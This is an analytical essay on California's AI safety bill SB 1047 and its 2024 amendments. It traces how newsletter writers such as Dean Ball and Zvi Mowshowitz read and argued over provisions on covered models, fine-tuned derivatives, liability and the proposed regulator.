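# Commentary on California's SB 1047: Dean Ball, Zvi Mowshowitz and other writers

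## SB 1047 and the writers who followed it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that aimed to prevent catastrophes involving the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Kohler wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment summary, that no other state effort on AI had stirred as much discussion and controversy. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic gave it measured support, and well-known AI researchers were divided.

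Much of the close reading of SB 1047 happened outside the newspapers. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, attacked the bill in his newsletter the week it was introduced. Zvi Mowshowitz, another newsletter writer, answered him and later published section-by-section guides to the text. Their argument is hard to follow without knowing the bill's mechanics, which are simpler than the statutory language suggests.

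In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that backs it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2024 analysis of SB 1047 named three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The first is the political arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI.

### What the bill would have required

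AI developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Wiener's bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, the same figure President Biden had used in his October 2023 executive order on AI. In May 2024, Mowshowitz estimated in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that no model then on the market, including GPT-4, had crossed this threshold, and that crossing it would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

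The definition changed between the first and final versions of the bill. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as Wiener introduced it, also covered any model likely to perform about as well on standard tests as one above the computing threshold, however little computing went into it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dropped that clause. Training had to use more than 10^26 operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold by regulation, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation unless the legislature passed another law.

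The harms in question were very large ones. In the first draft a "hazardous capability" was a model's capacity to enable any of the following, where the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
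- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts autonomously, in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

A "critical harm" was a harm on that list. The final text kept only the term "critical harm" and narrowed it to harms that a model caused or "materially" enabled. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Neither version covered biased answers or everyday scams.

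Under the final text, a developer about to train a covered model would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut down every copy under its own control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol, which was central to the scheme, was the company's own plan for preventing critical harm. It would have set out the company's protections, its tests and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The state would not have dictated the particular tests or safeguards. The company would have had to publish a redacted version, show the Attorney General the full version on request, and follow the plan.

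Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep the test results, and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. After that, it had to submit a yearly statement of compliance, undergo a yearly outside audit from 2026, and report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

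The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have sought a court order, damages or a civil penalty. The civil penalty for a developer's breach of these duties applied only if the violation had caused actual harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those caps were $10 million and $30 million. Damages for a catastrophe could have been far higher.

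Some provisions drew less argument. The bill would have barred retaliation against employees who reported violations and had the state plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute. Operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second would have had to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

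The early drafts had an additional requirement, and the first round of argument was largely about it. Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A developer that could do so certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. A model could also qualify by an easier route, if it would score lower on every relevant test than an existing model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Developers would submit the certificate to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that the August amendments removed from the bill.

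Wiener's first draft called the exemption a "positive safety determination". His amendments of 16 April, shown in the California Legislature's redline, renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so developers no longer had to consider seeking one. The June amendments removed the exemption.

### Copies, changes and open weights

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Models released this way are open-weight, though most people in the debate called them open source. A company cannot recall weights it has published, and it often doesn't know what others do with the copies.

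The most common way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. A business might fine-tune an open-weight model to answer questions about its products, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing to help with weapons. In the bill's first draft, any modified copy of a model counted as a "derivative model", and so did any combination of a model with other software. The person who made a derivative had no duties under the bill, but the original developer's duties extended to what others might do with it.

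That draft put no limit on how much retraining a model could undergo and still count as a derivative. In the final text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it. In his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving responsibility with the original developer below that threshold. The clause on lightly fine-tuned copies is clumsily drafted. Taken literally, it covers only copies whose fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, which would leave cheap fine-tunes out.

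### Seven months in Sacramento

The dates and votes below come from FastDemocracy's history of the bill (2024), a page on a legislative tracking site.

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 20 March to 16 May | Five amended versions in the Senate |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
| 5 and 20 June, 3 July | Three amended versions in the Assembly |
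| 19 and 22 August | Two further amended versions |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 29 September | Governor Newsom vetoes the bill |

Opposition to the bill grew in the legislature even as amendments made concessions to its critics. Nobody voted against it in its three Senate committees. In the three Assembly committees, the opposing votes rose from none in June to one in early July and three in mid-August. The number of senators opposed rose from one in May to nine by the end of August.

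### The writers in 2024

Dean Ball worked on state and local policy at Stanford's Hoover Institution when the bill appeared, and soon afterwards became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. On the welcome page of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he describes his outlook as classical liberal, "un-apologetically pro-progress", and sceptical of a large role for government in the economy. He began his first essay on the bill, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, by cautioning that he was not a lawyer and might get legal details wrong. He also stated an important though "not make-or-break" assumption of the piece, that open-source AI does the world more good than harm. A week later, in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, he pointed out that he had argued for some AI rules, namely reporting requirements on frontier models (the most capable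 ones) and mandatory safety standards in particular industries.

Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter with a weekly AI roundup that, by Ball's count, ran to well over 10,000 words. He thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and supported SB 1047 from the start, but he had little of the enthusiasm for government that critics tended to attribute to the bill's supporters. In his first post, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, he wrote that he was "generally against California trying to act like it is the federal government". He called CalCompute a terrible idea and saw clear economic downsides in a clause on uniform pricing. His larger complaint was that the bill was too lax, with loopholes, weak penalties and too little about the most extreme dangers. He still thought it would do more good than harm.

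Ball guessed that the two of them largely agreed that America overregulates housing and nuclear power. They disagreed about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently wreck its future. Ball thought neither was likely to persuade the other on that, so he proposed arguing about the text of the bill. This made the dispute better than most, because checking the text can sometimes settle a disagreement about what a clause means.

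Two journalists also followed the bill. Timothy B. Lee writes Understanding AI, a newsletter that explains AI and AI policy. Kelsey Piper covered the bill for Vox, once in a joint article with Sigal Samuel and Dylan Matthews. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson endorsed the bill in a post on his blog, *In Support of SB 1047*, and referred readers who wanted the details to Piper and her colleagues and to Mowshowitz.

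### Why newsletters mattered

The *San Francisco Chronicle* and the *Washington Post* covered SB 1047 in February, but according to Mowshowitz it drew little attention until about the end of April, when objections suddenly spread on Twitter and Substack. He and Ball had published their first readings by mid-February, so for about ten weeks anyone looking for a clause-by-clause account had little besides those two and the legislature's own documents. By mid-July the bill was national business news, and Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024), published in *Fortune*, called it a "flashpoint".

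The bill's text also kept changing. FastDemocracy lists twelve versions, including the one that went to the governor. Ball's February essay described a compulsory safety determination that became optional in April and was gone by late June. An explainer could go out of date in weeks, and few general reporters had reason to start over each time. Mowshowitz did start over, in February, around the beginning of May and again in August. When he copied the August text into his guide, the words that legislators had struck out appeared as ordinary text, and he had to find and delete them.

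*Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), an open letter against SB 1047 from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, called it "a long, complex bill". Mowshowitz, in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), called it relatively short but said it still needed close reading. The final version runs to more than twenty printed pages, and many of its sentences make sense only with the definitions at hand, so most people were never going to read it closely.

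Some writers relied on someone else's reading of the bill. Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, admitted in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that he had begun as a sceptic, partly because of claims on Twitter, and had changed his view because of Mowshowitz's account. Marginal Revolution, the blog of the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, drew attention to Ball, who opposed the bill. It linked to his first essay in February, and Ball credited that link with most of the attention the essay received. In April the blog published his short case against the bill, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. In August the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a briefing for reporters from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed Mowshowitz's guide as further reading alongside the bill.

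The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, described "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception" about SB 1047 and used two paragraphs of its opening synopsis to correct misconceptions.

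## February to June 2024: the argument over the first text

In his first essay on SB 1047, published in Hyperdimensional, Ball claimed that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". He said it would apply to startups as well as large companies. By his account, developers would have to rule out hazards before they trained a model, and would be guilty of a felony if they got this wrong. They would also have to follow all the guidance from a long list of bodies, and could never publish the weights of a model that lacked a safety certificate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who found the essay through a link from Tyler Cowen, replied that at least one of the two, Ball or himself, was "extremely mistaken about what this bill says". Both were partly mistaken on several points.

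### Startups and the benchmark clause

Ball's argument about startups was based on the benchmark clause, which covered any model with "similar performance" to the best models. He pointed out that open-source developers compete on efficiency, and that almost every week an open model matched GPT-3.5, the leading model of 2022, at a fraction of its size. Another clause covered models that fell below "the relevant threshold" on one benchmark but had "similar general capability". Ball could not find out what the threshold was, or what the capability had to be similar to.

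Mowshowitz found it "clear as day" that the definition covered models as good as the current best. He counted at most three existing models that might qualify (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude), none of them open. The open-weight developers that might one day have to worry were Meta and the French company Mistral, which are not small startups.

He was right about 2024, and Ball's comparison with GPT-3.5 doesn't show otherwise, because GPT-3.5 was well behind the frontier by then. The draft didn't make clear whether the performance threshold would rise with the state of the art, in which case a startup two years behind would never reach it, or stay at the 2024 level, which cheap models would eventually pass. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, said in a footnote that the words "in 2024" in the definition were a drafting leftover,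 which Wiener had agreed to remove. A later amendment nevertheless tied the performance test to what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, which fixed the threshold as Ball had feared. In his May Q&A, Mowshowitz granted that the clause might catch many more companies by 2027. He thought it should, because being cheap to train doesn't make a model less dangerous.

Ball left out the easier route to a certificate, which was open to models that scored below an already certified one. Mowshowitz thought this "automatically" freed any model behind the frontier, but that is too strong. If the leading companies had worked under safeguards instead of certifying their models, a startup might have had no certified model to compare its own with.

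### Before training

Ball also argued that the draft applied the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology must first be shown to be safe, to training as well as release. He wrote that developers can forecast a model's benchmark scores fairly well but not every specific ability, and that some abilities emerge unexpectedly during training.

Mowshowitz answered that the certificate was an "escape clause". He argued that a developer that could not give the assurance in advance could train the model under security precautions and test it afterwards. "But no one is saying you cannot train, unless I am missing something?" he wrote. He had missed a clause in the bill's first text that required a developer without a certificate to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.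 Ball had quoted the clause, but Mowshowitz left it out of his own list of the bill's duties.

The clause supports only part of Ball's claim. Avoiding an unreasonable risk is much easier than ruling out that a model "may come close" to a hazardous capability, and Ball acknowledged that developers could train without a certificate. But they would still have had to judge the dangers of a model that did not yet exist.

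Ball read the guidance requirement more accurately than Mowshowitz did. The draft required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which it defined to include applicable guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), industry best practices, practices commonly recognised by academic or nonprofit experts, and applicable standards from standards bodies. Ball asked what would happen when these conflicted. Mowshowitz replied that law does not work that way and that California would decide which standards were applicable, but nothing in the draft assigned that decision to the state. By June the list had shrunk to NIST, the Frontier Model Division and industry practice.

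Ball's clearest mistake was about perjury. He wrote that whoever signed the certificate would be guilty of a felony if they were wrong about the model's safety. Mowshowitz didn't address this in February, but in his May article in Asterisk he pointed out that under California law a person commits perjury only by stating something they know to be false. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, made the same point and listed the perjury claim among four common distortions, along with claims about certainty, shutdown and scope. The legal definition doesn't entirely resolve some critics' more modest worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision.

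Mowshowitz's supporting statistic was weak. In his Q&A, he cited nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, with none in the Northern District. The Northern District is a federal court district, so the figure probably covers federal convictions, and it has little bearing on how state prosecutors would treat a state certificate.

### The email to the wastewater plant

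In Ball's best-known example, a hacker with poor English tells a language model that he is the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and needs all employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polished email, and the hacker adds a malicious link and fakes the sender's address. Ball got GPT-4 to write such an email. He asked how a developer could rule out this kind of misuse without knowing how well every plant guards against phishing.

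Whether the email showed a "hazardous capability" depends on several conditions in the California Legislature's first text. The plant probably counted as critical infrastructure, which included systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on public health. Stolen passwords alone would not have been enough, because the attack had to do at least $500 million of damage, though related incidents could be added together. The model also had to "enable" the harm, a word loose enough to include writing an email.

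Ball's example fails the last condition, that the harm be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. In 2024 a hacker could get a fluent email from a weaker model or an English-speaking accomplice. Ball quoted this condition but did not apply it to his example. The condition also partly answers his question, because the developer would mainly have had to estimate how much the model added to an attacker's abilities.

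Mowshowitz, by contrast, understated the bill's scope when he listed phishing among the things it did not concern. The bill would have covered a phishing campaign that did $500 million of damage to infrastructure if the campaign would have been much harder to carry out without the AI model. At Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed a similar case involving a power plant and agreed that the law should be clearer.

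The AI researcher Quintin Pope raised a broader version of the worry, which Mowshowitz discussed in his Q&A. Cybercrime did about $12.5 billion of damage in 2023, according to the FBI. If 5 percent of criminals used the best open model, it would play some part in $625 million of damage a year, even if it made no attack worse. Mowshowitz replied that the cyberattack category covered only attacks on critical infrastructure. He argued that the catch-all category of threats of "comparable severity" could not include every $500 million of harm, because then the specific categories would have no purpose. This is a good argument about how to read a statute, though he still proposed extra wording to rule out diffuse harms.

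### Open models

The draft let a developer release a covered model without a certificate if it took certain steps. As Ball quoted them, the developer had to "prevent an individual from being able to use" the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Nobody can guarantee that for weights anyone can download. But Ball left out the start of the list, which required the developer to implement "reasonable safeguards and requirements" to those ends. Mowshowitz replied that the bill would ban no existing open model, and that people who called a safety test a ban were in effect admitting that open models could not be made safe.

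Ball's phrase "all new open source AI models" was an exaggeration. Most would have been too weak for the bill to cover, and a developer could have certified a stronger one that had no dangerous abilities. But Ball was roughly right about open models that did have them, because a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, and safeguards on open weights are easy to remove. According to Brookings, removing them from the leading open models took under $2.50 and 45 minutes' work. Alexander accepted that the bill would eventually stop companies from releasing the most capable models openly, but wrote that this sounded good.

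Writers also disagreed about the shutdown rule. In an April email to Cowen, Ball suggested that the bill's requirements, "or very strong incentives", to be able to cut off users could make open release of frontier models nearly impossible. The rule covered copies in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", and Mowshowitz took this to exempt copies that others had downloaded. Alexander found the wording slightly ambiguous, but reported that Asterisk had checked with Wiener's office, which confirmed the narrower meaning. The amendments of 20 June created a new ambiguity. Brookings explained that the amended rule covered derivatives only if they were under the developer's control, but set no such limit for "a covered model". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li therefore had some basis in the text when she complained that summer that the "kill switch" would hurt open-source AI.

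In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) proposed that the law regulate the deployment of AI models, including inside companies, but not their release. He used "release" to mean handing over a model's weights and code, and "deploy" to mean running a system that uses them and affects something outside it, as ChatGPT does. He reasoned that weights are only a list of numbers and do nothing until someone deploys them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly deploy their models, while open-source developers release theirs.

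The distinction is useful, but it doesn't solve the safety problem as fully as Howard suggested. Someone who downloads a model to plan an attack is also deploying it, and is unlikely to follow the rules. Mowshowitz had made this objection in May to an earlier proposal by Howard to regulate use. He argued that once a dangerous capability is on the internet, a government can punish people afterwards or watch everyone, and he asked what the third option was.

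### The readings travel

Ball's argument was less careful in the email that Cowen published on Marginal Revolution in April. Ball no longer mentioned that he was not a lawyer. He wrote that developers had to "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability, when the draft required them to "reasonably exclude the possibility". He said the bill concerned autonomous models causing "tens of millions in damage", when the figure was $500 million. He still raised the possibility of jail, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis shows that by 20 March the bill protected developers who made a good-faith error about a certificate, provided they reported it in time and stopped operating the model until they complied.

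Brookings found critics still using the word "guarantee" or "prove" after June, when the standard was "reasonable assurance" and the bill stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Ball had more excuse, because he wrote before that wording applied to the certificate.

Mowshowitz's Q&A responded to the burst of objections around the end of April. At its centre was a flow chart of duties, which went roughly as follows:

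1. A model trained on less than 10^26 operations, and not expected to match the best of 2024, carried no duties.
2. A derivative of someone else's model carried none for the person who made it. The duties stayed with the original developer.
3. A covered model weaker than an existing safe or exempt one qualified for a limited duty exemption, as the certificate was now called.
4. For any other covered model, the developer had to secure the weights, build a shutdown capability, implement the covered guidance and write a safety protocol.
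5. After training, the developer tested the model and could claim the exemption if the results allowed it.
6. Without the exemption, the developer could release the model with reasonable safeguards, or decide not to release it.

The chart was much easier to use than the statute, and it corrected a common belief that nobody could train a model without an exemption. But it again left out the clause about refraining from training, as did the condensed version in Asterisk.

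Alexander recommended both pieces, but he relayed more doubts than Mowshowitz had. He knew of the training clause from other critics, thought it made less sense than the other rules, and wanted it clarified. He offered bets that no big AI company would leave California over the bill, that Meta would not soon stop releasing open models, and that compliance would not take a large share of company budgets. He also told readers that many opponents were "just outright lying about" the bill, or at least heavily misrepresenting it. Readers who came to the bill through Cowen had been told it was "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

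### Two faults and the June amendments

Mowshowitz conceded two serious drafting faults. One was the definition of a derivative model, which put no limit on retraining. If a company had spent 10^27 operations turning Meta's largest Llama model into something far more capable, it would have had no duties under the bill, and Meta would have been responsible for the result. Mowshowitz had seen nothing wrong with the definition in February, and in his Q&A he credited Pope and another critic, Jon Askonas, with pointing out the problem.

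The other fault was in the test that decided Ball's phishing example, which compared an attack with one that used no covered model. The drafters chose this comparison because otherwise, if two companies sold equally dangerous models, each could have escaped blame by saying that the criminals would have used the other's. But once covered models were in wide use, almost any complicated task would be harder without one, and even help with payroll might count. Mowshowitz wanted to compare the attack with what someone could do using models already known to be safe.

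The California Legislature's text of 5 June changed both provisions. An Assembly committee proposed replacing them again later that month.

| Provision | Mowshowitz's proposal, May | Text of 5 June | Committee's text, 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining that makes a new developer responsible | 25% of the original computing or 10^26 operations, whichever is lower | More than 25% of the original computing | At least 3×10^25 operations |
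| Comparison for harm | Access to covered models known to be safe | Access to models that are not covered or are exempt | None; an exception for publicly accessible information |
| $500 million threshold | Adjust for inflation | Adjusted from 2026 | Adjusted from 2026 |
| Models covered | Clarify the benchmark clause | Benchmark clause gone; training must also cost over $100 million | $100 million floor kept |

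In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), Mowshowitz welcomed the new rule on derivatives as "essentially how I suggested this clause be fixed". His version would have been stricter only for original models trained on more than 4×10^26 operations. He was also pleased with the new comparison.

Mowshowitz lamented the $100 million floor, which he called "The Big Flip". The bill would originally have covered more developers as training became more efficient. Now the amount of computing needed to qualify would rise as prices fell, because $100 million would buy more of it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had recently put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $70 million, or $110 million on rented chips, so the dollar threshold might soon be the only one that mattered. Mowshowitz blamed the change on lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims". He still hoped it would do little practical damage, since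 the largest models would cost far more than $100 million anyway.

The floor dealt with the objection Ball had made in February. Brookings later called the idea that the bill applied directly to startups perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation. It also wrote that the bill had originally defined its scope by computing power alone, which is incorrect because the first draft had the benchmark clause. The charge of misrepresentation fits people who repeated the startup claim after June much better than it fits Ball.

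It is unclear whether the drafters took the two fixes from Mowshowitz. The 25 percent figure suggests they did, and he had some contact with Wiener, who had answered his question about federal law. But Mowshowitz did not claim this, and others were making similar proposals. His own Q&A mentioned one from Dan Hendrycks, who had a far more direct route to the drafters because he directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was a sponsor of the bill. In Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, Wiener presented the fine-tuning change as a clarification and credited nobody. Wherever the fixes came from, the match shows that Mowshowitz had identified a real fault and a workable repair.

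The 25 percent rule also had a weakness, which Howard illustrated with the Chinese model Qwen 2. Outsiders had fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and their version gave entirely different answers about Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs. Under the rule, Qwen's developer would still have been responsible for that version. The example shows how little training it can take to change a model's behaviour, but not that the same amount could teach it to design a weapon.

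The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) raised the same doubt about the replacement figure. It compared a leaked estimate that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) with OpenAI's statement that roughly 200,000 could begin to change a model's behaviour, about 65 million times fewer. Its solution was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027.

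When it explained these amendments, the committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce but none of the newsletter writers. It abolished the limited duty exemption partly because the Chamber complained that a developer "cannot train a model until such a determination is made", a misreading that Mowshowitz had spent much of May correcting. The committee's summary of duties before training includes nothing like the clause about refraining from training, which Mowshowitz had overlooked. The committee also dropped the comparison that had defeated Ball's phishing example. The new exception covered only information that was already publicly accessible, which a newly written email is not, so Ball's example was arguably stronger for a time than when he first gave it.

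## Summer 2024: the regulator, liability and the amended bill

By June, legislators had fixed some of the bill's faults, and Ball turned to the problem of the regulator itself. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional, he argued that an office set up to police AI models would eventually serve people who wanted to keep AI out of their own line of work. He was discussing the draft that came out of an Assembly committee in June, but he meant the argument to apply to any regulator of AI models, even one created by a well-drafted law.

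### An office with little to do

Ball asked his readers to assume that, over ten or twenty years, AI is likely to clash with the interests of politically influential groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. He also asked them to assume that regulators respond to pressure from those groups, or from politicians who are under pressure themselves.

He then asked them to imagine working at the Frontier Model Division. If people were using AI to make bioweapons, the FBI and other agencies would step in, and the Division would have less to do than its founders expected. If the models turned out to be less dangerous, it would have almost nothing to do, because it had no power to approve models and mostly filed paperwork. Either way, its staff, like the staff of any new office, would want to prove its worth.

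Suppose that parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public school enrolment falls, and the teachers' unions become alarmed. Ball expected general-purpose models to beat specialised ones, so the models teaching these children would probably be ones the Division oversaw. Legislators and unions ask the Division whether the models are biased and whether they follow the state curriculum. The Division has no legal authority over either question, but it wants to protect its budget and it holds the companies' safety certificates. Its staff re-examine whether a company's assurances were "reasonable". The Division sends the company a stern letter, perhaps followed by a subpoena or a lawsuit, and the legislature rewards it with more staff and wider powers.

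This is a prediction about incentives, so the bill's text can't refute it. But the bill would have limited the office's leverage. Only the Attorney General could have sued, and only over mass casualties or $500 million of damage, not lesson plans.

Ball had a stronger case on fine-tuned models, where the bill had a real gap. Its $100 million cost floor applied only to newly trained models. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning used enough computing operations, whatever it cost, as the California Assembly committee's analysis confirms. Ball wrote that the Division could change the threshold "at will" and so cover almost any model used in schools or law firms. He did not mention that this power would begin only in 2027.

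A reader who shared Ball's worries replied under the essay that having no law might be worse. The reader expected a scandal sooner or later, perhaps over a chatbot tricked into saying something racist. Politicians with no agency to turn to would then hastily write a broader law, subject to the same bad incentives. Mowshowitz made the same argument in August, and Ball eventually accepted that the risk was real, calling it "the major trade off of my proposed approach". The objection depends on the assumption that a modest law already on the books would satisfy legislators after a scandal. They might just as easily have expanded it, as Ball feared. Nobody in the exchange offered historical cases to help decide which was more likely.

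### The first panel

Ball had already made part of this argument in May, on the *Emergency Pod* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, brought him together with the software entrepreneur Steve Newman and Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. Ball pointed out that AI companies would fund the Division through fees and fines, much as nuclear operators fund the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He thought this would both tempt the Division to favour the companies and protect it from budget cuts if worries about AI faded. Calvin answered that the Division would issue no licences and make no binding rules. He said he shared Ball's doubts about a central AI regulator but did not think the bill created one.

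The recording is also evidence about where the June fix for derivative models came from. Labenz proposed a limit on how much retraining the original developer should answer for, and mentioned 10, 25 and 50 percent of the original training. He said he had been considering the idea before he saw a more concrete version in a post Mowshowitz was about to publish. Calvin, a sponsor's lawyer, said such an amendment seemed reasonable. He had therefore heard the proposal, and heard it linked to Mowshowitz, before the 25 percent rule entered the bill, though he may also have heard it from others.

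### The August amendments

Anthropic wrote to Wiener in the summer, offering to support the bill if he amended it. On 15 August, Wiener announced a set of changes, many of them along the lines Anthropic had suggested. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed them for the sponsors. The main ones were these:

- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against it.
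- Fines became available only after harm or an imminent threat.
- The penalty of perjury was gone. Developers would send signed statements of compliance to the Attorney General, under existing law on false documents.
- The Frontier Model Division was gone too. An existing body, the Government Operations Agency, took over three of its tasks: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, which grew from five members to nine, would oversee this work.
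- The bill gained its $10 million floor for fine-tunes.

Another change limited the bill to harms that a developer had caused or "materially enabled". According to Calvin, a developer would not be liable if the attacker could have done the same thing just as easily without its model. This restored a version of the comparison that the Assembly committee had dropped in June, and again weakened Ball's phishing example.

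In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz welcomed several of these changes and regretted others. He found it "rather scary" to save serious fines until after a disaster that might be enormous. A court could still order a company to stop beforehand, but he thought such an order would be hard to obtain. In his short summary, he wrote that the Attorney General could fine a developer whose violation led to a critical harm, but the clause he quoted further down was broader, requiring only harm to a person or to property, or an imminent threat.

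Mowshowitz later compared the amended bill with the requests in Anthropic's letter. He judged that Wiener had fully granted three of six major requests, mostly granted two and refused one, which concerned identity checks for cloud customers. Weighting the requests by importance, he put the total at 75 percent or more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said the changes went halfway.

### Who answers for a fine-tune

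Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing, using more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The bill covers the model, and the company is its developer. The company publishes the weights, and two other firms fine-tune them.

The first firm spends $4 million and has no duties under the bill. The original company must still take reasonable care that copies like this one don't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second firm spends $12 million and uses more than 3×10^25 operations. Because this passes both thresholds, the firm becomes the developer of a new covered model and is responsible for it.

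If the original company broke the rules and harm followed, the state could fine it up to 10 percent of $150 million, or $15 million. For a later violation, the limit would be 30 percent, or $45 million. Damages would be added to the fine and could be far larger.

Whether the second firm would have become responsible for the model depended on the price of computing. Jack Clark's figures from the June debate, $70 million to $110 million for 10^26 operations, imply that 3×10^25 would cost $21 million to $33 million. At those prices, a $12 million fine-tune would have used fewer than 3×10^25 operations, and the original company would have remained responsible for it. Mowshowitz expected the cost of 3×10^25 operations to drop below $10 million by 2027, when $10 million would become the effective limit.

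The new floor almost completely resolved Ball's complaint from June. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech confirmed that the agency could not lower it. If Mowshowitz was right about prices, the agency could have exempted models from the law but could not, in practice, have brought more under it.

### The Board and the Division

Ball had thought Anthropic's letter sensible and had hoped for a compromise, but the amended text disappointed him. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in Hyperdimensional, he wrote that the Division "still exists in all but name". A Board inside the Government Operations Agency would issue guidelines, which he thought were likely to become rules in practice. Mowshowitz wrote that the Division was gone. He pointed out that developers only had to "consider" the guidance, and that the reports that would have gone to the Division now went mostly to the Attorney General.

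Ball was right that the important tasks had survived, and one now gave the state more power, because the agency would write binding regulations for auditors, whereas the Division could only have advised them. Ball later described how someone might abuse this power. If the rules required auditors to inspect how customers used a model, a company that had published its weights could never pass, because it wouldn't have that information. Mowshowitz noticed that four of the nine Board members needed no particular expertise.

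But the office Ball described in his June essay needed paperwork to handle, staff looking for work and the power to lower a threshold. The amendments removed that power and moved most of the paperwork elsewhere. Oversight was still open to political influence, since California's Attorney General is an elected politician with ambitions of his own.

In late August, Ball, Calvin and Newman returned to The Cognitive Revolution podcast for *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Ball said the bill was "very much improved" since February and his worries about the regulator were "meaningfully significantly lower". He had come to see the Government Operations Agency as a provider of back-office services, such as personnel and IT, with no experience of regulating a new technology. He now thought the agency might just as easily produce bland checklists as seize power. In that case, companies would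 tick the boxes, everyone would relax, and something terrible might get through. Only days earlier, he had taken a very different view, using the phrase "in all but name".

### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The amended bill used the language of negligence, but Ball feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability", especially for companies that published their models.

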